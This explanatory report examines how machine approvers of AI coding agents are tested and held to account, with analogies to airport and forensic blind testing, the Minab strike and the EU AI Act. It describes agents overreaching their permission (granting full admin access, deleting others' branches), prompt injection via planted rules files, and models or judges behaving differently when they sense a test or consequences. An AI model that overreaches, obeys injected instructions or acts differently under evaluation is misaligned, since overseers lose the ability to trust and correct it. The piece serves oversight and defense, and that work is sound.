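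One reason is that many planted images look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) describes a study in which 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged that 24% contained visible errors, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software added the weapon to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the weapon to a bag. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real weapons.

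Planting weapons should also improve screeners' performance, because it makes weapons less rare and so reduces the low-prevalence effect. But the scores then measure how well screeners do when about three bags in 100 contain a weapon. Screeners may do worse if the airport stops planting weapons.

### Apollo's attacks on auto mode

Rahman's payments can't motivate a machine approver, because it doesn't need wages or rest. Testers can still use planted cases to measure its mistakes, and its developers can then correct or replace it. Testing a machine is also easier than testing people, because testers can send thousands of planted requests to a copy of the approver, repeat the same request to see whether the verdict changes, and rerun the whole test after every update. A wrong approval during the test does no harm, because no agent is waiting to carry out the command.

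Apollo Research tested auto mode with planted cases. Over two weeks, it inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, much as airports insert weapons into images of real bags. Anthropic then strengthened the approver, mainly by giving it more facts about the user's project. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set it had kept back.

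The second set was a **held-out set**, meaning test cases that the people who adjust a system never see. Without one, it's hard to know whether an adjustment also works on new cases. For example, Anthropic could have given the approver a list of the attacks Apollo had shared and told it to block them. The approver would then have caught every shared attack without getting better at catching new ones.

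The 7% covers both sets, so it may somewhat understate the approver's miss rate on new attacks. Suppose the approver originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks. After the changes, it caught about half of those but missed about 2% of the 88% it had caught before, so its miss rate on new attacks would be about 8%.

A held-out set loses its value with use. If Anthropic studied the attacks that still got through and adjusted the approver again, Apollo would need a third set. Even if Apollo disclosed only the scores, Anthropic could try many versions and keep the one that happened to score best, which would inflate the final score.

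Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary use. Apollo designed the attacks to find the approver's weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But commands aimed at the wrong target can be harder to catch than attacks, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 7%. The announcement also doesn't say whether the strengthened approver blocks more acceptable actions. A test containing only attacks can't measure that.

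A test can also produce an impressive result that has little to do with the approver. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. But with all permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or less than one in 720. The agents themselves ignored nearly all the attacks, so the approver had almost nothing to catch. To measure an approver, testers need to send it bad actions directly or use an agent that proposes them.

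### When the approver can recognise a test

A planted case measures ordinary performance only if the approver treats it like ordinary work. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the police, quality staff try to ensure this by inventing cases, with suspects and addresses, and sending them in through the police property room (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Analysts completed 901 of these cases from 2015 to 2018 and recognised 51 as tests.

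Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write more messily or with the other hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. An examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

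The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly reporting that a case is a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. The quality staff use these reports to make later tests more realistic. Some analysts may have recognised a test without reporting it, so the number recognised could be higher than 51.

People seem to behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, which may make them look more accurate than they are in routine work. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more mistakes on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

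A machine approver could pick up similar clues, such as a project full of placeholder names or a sudden change in the agent's style where the attack begins. If trained on many artificial attacks, it might learn to block whatever looks artificial, without intending to deceive anyone. It would then miss few attacks in tests and more in real use. A model that was trying to hide a weakness could use the same clues deliberately.

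Reading the approver's reasoning may not reveal this. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. They then repeated the test with an extra sentence about what the scores would lead to, such as retraining or releasing the model that wrote the responses. The judges usually became more lenient. In the largest shift, a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of a set of subtly harmful responses, down from 33.1%. The researchers searched this model's reasoning in 4,560 judgments with an extra sentence and found no mention of the consequences.

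These models are now well out of date, and they were told about consequences, not that they were being tested. But the experiment shows that a single sentence can change a judge's verdicts without any sign of it in the judge's reasoning. Testers should therefore give an approver exactly the instructions it gets in normal use.

Reasoning can still help when a model mentions its suspicions of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a second model to search the first model's reasoning for two kinds of awareness: suspecting that the user wants to evaluate it, and recognising a question as a test question. A researcher checked 50 examples and agreed with the second model on 47 about whether the reasoning showed either kind. This method can't detect awareness that the model never puts into words, and it can't be used on Claude Code's quick filter,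 which gives no reasoning.

Testers could also check the planted cases themselves by mixing them with real ones and asking a separate model to tell them apart. If the model succeeds, the approver may be able to as well, and the features the model relied on show what needs to change. Failure offers some reassurance, though the approver might still detect a difference that the other model missed.

### Planted mistakes that are too easy

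A planted case can look real and still be unlike the mistakes that agents make. Software testing has had this problem for years. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) studied fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Researchers often compare fuzzers by planting bugs in ordinary software and counting how many each one finds.

Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of computing time in total. In 16 test programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs, but none of the 50 real bugs that people had already reported in the same programs. The planted bugs tended to be in parts of the code that run often, where a fuzzer reaches them easily. Some simple techniques also worked particularly well on the planted bugs because of how they were built, so a developer could improve a fuzzer's score without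 making it better at finding real bugs.

Anthropic's March 2026 tests may show a similar gap, since auto mode missed 5.7% of invented data leaks but 17% of real overreach. The difference doesn't prove that the invented cases were too easy, because leaking data and exceeding the user's permission are different mistakes. But an organisation that had tested only the invented leaks would have overestimated how well the approver catches overreach.

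One remedy is to plant copies of real mistakes, with the names and details changed. Testers can add cases from audits and users' complaints, but the set will still lack any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed or thought of.

### Who checks the tests

The people who write the tests make mistakes too. In Houston, every unexpected result on a planted case came from how the quality staff had prepared it. Once, they accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. When an approver disagrees with the answer key, someone should check the key before correcting the approver.

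An organisation that tests approvers should also decide beforehand what counts as a miss, or a score of 100% may hide mistakes. Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 planted cases satisfactorily. In one of them, though, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, so nobody did it. The laboratory added another check in response, but still counted the case as satisfactory because the drug analysis was right.

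People may disagree on the right answer for some actions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes a test of whether agents exceed their authority, in which an AI judge reads the record of each task. In a sample, human and AI judgments agreed 97% of the time. In one case where they differed, the AI judge treated information from the context as permission, while the person read the permission more narrowly. If testers leave such cases out, they won't learn how an approver handles the decisions that are probably hardest. It may be better to keep these cases in a separate group and check whether the approver asks the user.

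Somebody has to check the planted cases too, so the regress returns, but only to a limited extent. A few people can review 300 cases in a few days, and the approver's results on those cases are then evidence about millions of decisions. The testers can also make the cases easy to review. If a user asks an agent to "delete only my branches" and the agent's command deletes a colleague's, almost anyone can confirm that the approver should block it.

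It helps if the people who write the tests have nothing to gain from a good score. Houston's quality staff work separately from the analysts and report directly to senior management. Apollo is a separate company from Anthropic and kept its held-out attacks secret, although Anthropic published the results.

Even independent tests achieve little if nobody acts on the results. *Aviation Security*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the TSA's covert airport tests after the TSA had found deficiencies in its own testing process. According to Defense Daily, the audit found that one of the two offices running the tests couldn't ensure the quality of its results. The other produced good results and had submitted nine security weaknesses for correction since 2015, but by September 2018 the TSA's formal process hadn't resolved any of them. More recently, undercover inspectors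 raised serious concerns about airport screening, including whether scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes now that passengers may keep them on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) reports that their classified findings stalled inside the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department.

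## Who sets the limits and who answers for the outcome

Organisations can rule out some actions beforehand, so that no approver has to decide on them. They can do this with a sandbox or with narrow permissions, which give an agent's account only the access that a task needs.

At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The machine approver blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. If the agent's own account had lacked permission to grant that role, the outcome wouldn't have depended on the approver.

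Anthropic also has **hard denies**, rules for actions that its approver should never allow, such as sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the approver is a language model and still has to recognise an upload as a leak, so a hard deny is less certain to block the leak than withholding the permission the agent would need.

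### Enforced limits and written instructions

Many developers write an agent's limits in a file such as CLAUDE.md. The agent usually tries to follow them, but nothing forces it to. By contrast, ordinary software enforces permission rules by checking each command before it runs and blocking any that match a rule.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how often developers could have used an enforced rule instead of a written one. "Never run npm publish" is easy to enforce because the software only has to recognise one command, whereas enforcing "Never put customer secrets in logs" requires judging what counts as a secret. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classed 870 of them as security rules. About 4% to 16% of these had a matching control in Claude Code, depending on how closely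 the control had to fit.

Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages and largely agreed on which rules had a match. The extraction missed about a third of the security rules in the files, so the percentages describe only the rules it found. They also leave out anything a team could enforce by writing its own small program. Yan's main concern is that the file gives no feedback on whether a rule is enforceable, so a developer who has written "never" may believe that the rule will be enforced.

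*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one in an experiment. Four programming agents worked on small software projects with their permission prompts switched off. In some projects, three of the agents also encountered a temptation, such as a powerful access key next to an expired one. Some runs included a 278-word rules file. In many runs, a simple filter with no language model stood between the agent and a mock online service and blocked forbidden requests.

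In 90 runs behind the filter, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The filter blocked every attempt. When Dhuri removed the filter and gave the agents a neutral file without the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a script error, Dhuri never tested the rules file at these boundaries without the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how much the file would have achieved alone.

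The file had one unwelcome effect, because two of its instructions conflicted. One was to do exactly what the task required, and the other was to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks didn't require. Three agents followed the task. Codex added the safeguard, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. An agent given conflicting instructions has to choose between them, and the person who wrote the file may not learn which one it followed.

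Written limits are still worth having because they can keep an agent from attempting out-of-scope actions. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agents stopped proposing such actions once the request stated the scope. If an agent tries anyway, an enforced limit prevents the damage.

Enforcing limits can also make agents less successful and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 89 tasks with and without restrictions. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only approved websites, couldn't change most files and had no administrator rights. Their success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost per task rose the most, apparently because agents differ in how long they keep trying after a refusal.

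Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, which could account for up to eight percentage points of each agent's loss. The other 82 had a permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one through an error message. Many of the additional failures came from running out of time. Agents might do better if developers told them about the limits as well as enforcing them, although Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this.

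### Who can change the rules

Enforcing a rule avoids the fatigue and persuasion that can affect human reviewers, but people still have to trust whoever wrote the rule. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can edit a project's rules file. A developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the attacker has added an instruction to the file to upload an archive to an outside server first. An organisation that granted every permission requested in the file would have allowed the upload.

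The researchers' method tests which permissions a task needs. A language model lists the permissions that a rules file requests. The agent does the task with all of them, then repeats it with a different one removed each time. For example, if the task is to rename a function, and the function still passes its tests when the agent can't contact an outside server, the task didn't need that permission and the method flags the file as suspicious. It flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file.

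The result depends on the attacker being unable to edit the tests. An attacker who could edit both the tests and the rules file could write tests that require the upload. This approach therefore means trusting the author of the tests instead of the author of the rules, so someone trustworthy has to write the tests independently of the rules file.

Users can also remove limits that slow them down, so those limits aren't very firm. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals bypassed, and according to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. Bypassing approvals removes every check, while the other choice may remove only a single tedious question. Bypassing can also be sensible on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran on one.

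An employer's administrators can set the approval mode for the whole organisation, so that employees can't choose their own. They can also add hard denies, which block an action even when an employee asks for it. Employees then have to trust the administrators and Anthropic, which can change the approver in an update.

This is still progress, because people change rules far less often than agents act. An organisation whose agents take 6,000 actions an hour might change its rules ten times a week. Two people could read each change carefully, which they could never do for each action. They should take the most care over changes that loosen a rule, and the agents should be unable to make such changes.

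### Approving an action and answering for it

Somebody still has to answer for what agents do within the limits. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor might be a company and the forum a court, which can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences.

People confuse accountability with transparency, explanation and legal liability. A company that publishes its approval logs is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody can act on them. Explaining why an approver allowed an action isn't enough either, unless somebody judges the explanation. Legal liability can make a company pay for damage without establishing what went wrong, which the review calls "punishment without proof."

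A person who approves an agent's action may have had only a few seconds to decide and no way to see what the command would affect. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that authors often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Someone facing a permission prompt usually has the authority to refuse the action but often lacks the evidence to judge it.

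Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term **moral crumple zone** for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Permission prompts could easily create a moral crumple zone. If an agent destroys a database after an employee's sixtieth approval of the day, the log will contain the employee's name, but not the name of the manager who decided that one person could supervise so many agents.

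An approver who had the time, information and authority to stop an action, but approved it without looking, still deserves some of the blame. It is hard to tell afterwards whether an approver had all three. It helps to distinguish **ceremonial review**, in which a person's approval is a formality, from **substantive review**, in which the person could understand the action and stop it.

A record that somebody approved an action does not by itself show what information they had. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a website hosted by the European Commission, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI system's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may know that the override happened but not what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed or which version of the model produced it. Without those details, nobody can fairly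 judge the clinician's decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). The strike was part of a campaign in which Maven, a military planning system made by Palantir, helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Newsweek, November 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

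Maven raises the same question about what a person's approval is worth, though it isn't an agent with permission prompts. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises the Pentagon AI chief's description of how Maven combined radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and drew up plans of attack.

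Most reports agree that the information about the school was out of date. The US military had classified the building as a naval facility. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

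Semafor's sources blame people, but Torpey cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on Palantir's technology. Both accounts could be right, because people can rely too heavily on software that shows them an outdated record.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise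 online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting this target.

Nobody outside the investigation can yet establish whether any AI system proposed the school as a target, who approved the strike, what they saw or how long they had. The pace of the campaign doesn't settle how long they had. One person reviewing a thousand targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, too little for careful review, but 100 teams sharing the work would have had almost two and a half hours per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

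Even if a human made the final decision, that person isn't necessarily the one who should answer for it. If the last reviewer saw only a record of a naval facility, a second reviewer with the same record would probably have approved the strike too. In that case, the people best placed to prevent it were those who maintained the target records, those who should have passed on the analyst's note, and the commanders who decided what checks a strike required. Blaming the last reviewer or the software would protect all of them.

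Those who hold others to account also need to know the facts. In July, a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school in Iran. Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation that same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). According to Newsweek, the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

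### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a case like Minab.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

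The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. (Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the high-risk duties have applied since August 2026, which was the original date.)

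The Act may not fit agents well. Many agents may fall outside the high-risk class, because the class depends largely on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that tidies up code usually isn't. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, the maker of a general-purpose system can keep it out of the class only by consistently excluding high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the rest of the material suggests that the system can be used in those ways.

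For agents in the high-risk class, *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 assumes people can follow what a system is doing as it happens and stop it in a safe state, and that these assumptions often fail. A stop button would prevent the agent's next action but wouldn't restore branches it had already deleted.

The paper also finds a gap between the duties of developers and those of the organisations that use their systems. Developers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the user organisation. That organisation must appoint competent people with the authority to act, and must monitor the system, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to carry out the measures the developer specified. An organisation could therefore receive a well-designed review process and make little use of it.

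Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how often the overseers catch mistakes, either. Making people aware of over-reliance is unlikely to be enough, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects despite a warning about the automatic checks. The word "effectively" gives regulators some room to ask for evidence such as results on planted cases. The Act also doesn't require people to approve every action, so an organisation could probably use a machine approver for most decisions as long as people oversee it properly.

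The maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident if it can establish a causal link between the system and the incident. That link can be hard to establish with agents, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, its tools and the customer's settings, and the records may be split among several companies. The maker must investigate, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds no specific requirement to report the result.

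### Who should have the last word

Who should make the final check depends on the question. Only the user can say what they meant by "old branches", so the user should decide what the agent may touch. But users want their task finished, and a mistake may harm someone else, such as a colleague whose branch the agent deletes. Users also see too few bad actions to judge how often their approver misses one.

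The organisation that deploys the agent is better placed to do that. It controls the accounts and the logs, it can set the same limits for everyone, and it suffers if an agent damages its systems. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were starting to bypass all checks. Since mid-May, about 10% of its sessions have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the approver is useful, but Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to know how many should have been blocked.

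An employer can also have an incentive to accept weak oversight, because it benefits from faster work immediately, while the harm may come much later or fall on its customers. After an accident, the employer may find it more convenient to blame the employee who approved the action than its own decision to give the agent so much access.

**The developer** knows the most about the approver and can correct a mistake for every customer at once. But Anthropic and OpenAI build approvers, sell the products that contain them and publish tests of how well they work, so even accurate results can give a flattering impression. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The difference lies mainly in the models rather than the approvers, because with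 the safeguards off, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and almost none against Claude. OpenAI's safeguards therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Readers can work this out because Anthropic published all these figures. It also noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. The conflict of interest is a reason to want the underlying data and tests by others, but not to dismiss the results.

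An outside auditor, such as Apollo Research, has no product to defend. But an auditor who depends on developers for work has a reason not to embarrass them, and a developer who dislikes a result may be able to keep it private. Developers could reduce both problems by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors at random, and by agreeing before the tests begin that the results will be published. Auditors would also need access to real approval decisions.

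The AI Act doesn't rely much on such auditors. Developers mostly assess their own systems' compliance, and the Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Even deciding whether a system is high-risk can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

**A regulator**, unlike an auditor, can compel a company to hand over records and punish it if it doesn't. The regulator doesn't profit from sales of the approver, but it may depend on the industry for expertise. The European committee that writes the AI Act's technical standards draws its members largely from industry, and academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. Governments also use AI. The Pentagon investigated its own strike on Minab and withheld the findings, so lawmakers, and ultimately voters, have to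 demand an answer.

A regulator will never review individual approvals, so it can't take over accountability for them. In the case of the deleted branches, the organisation should probably answer to the colleague who lost work. It chose the agent and decided what the agent's account could delete, and it can restore the branches if it kept a record of them. It can then take the matter up with the developer if the approver misread the request, or with the user if the user had switched the approver off. The colleague shouldn't have to work out who was at fault before anyone repairs the damage.
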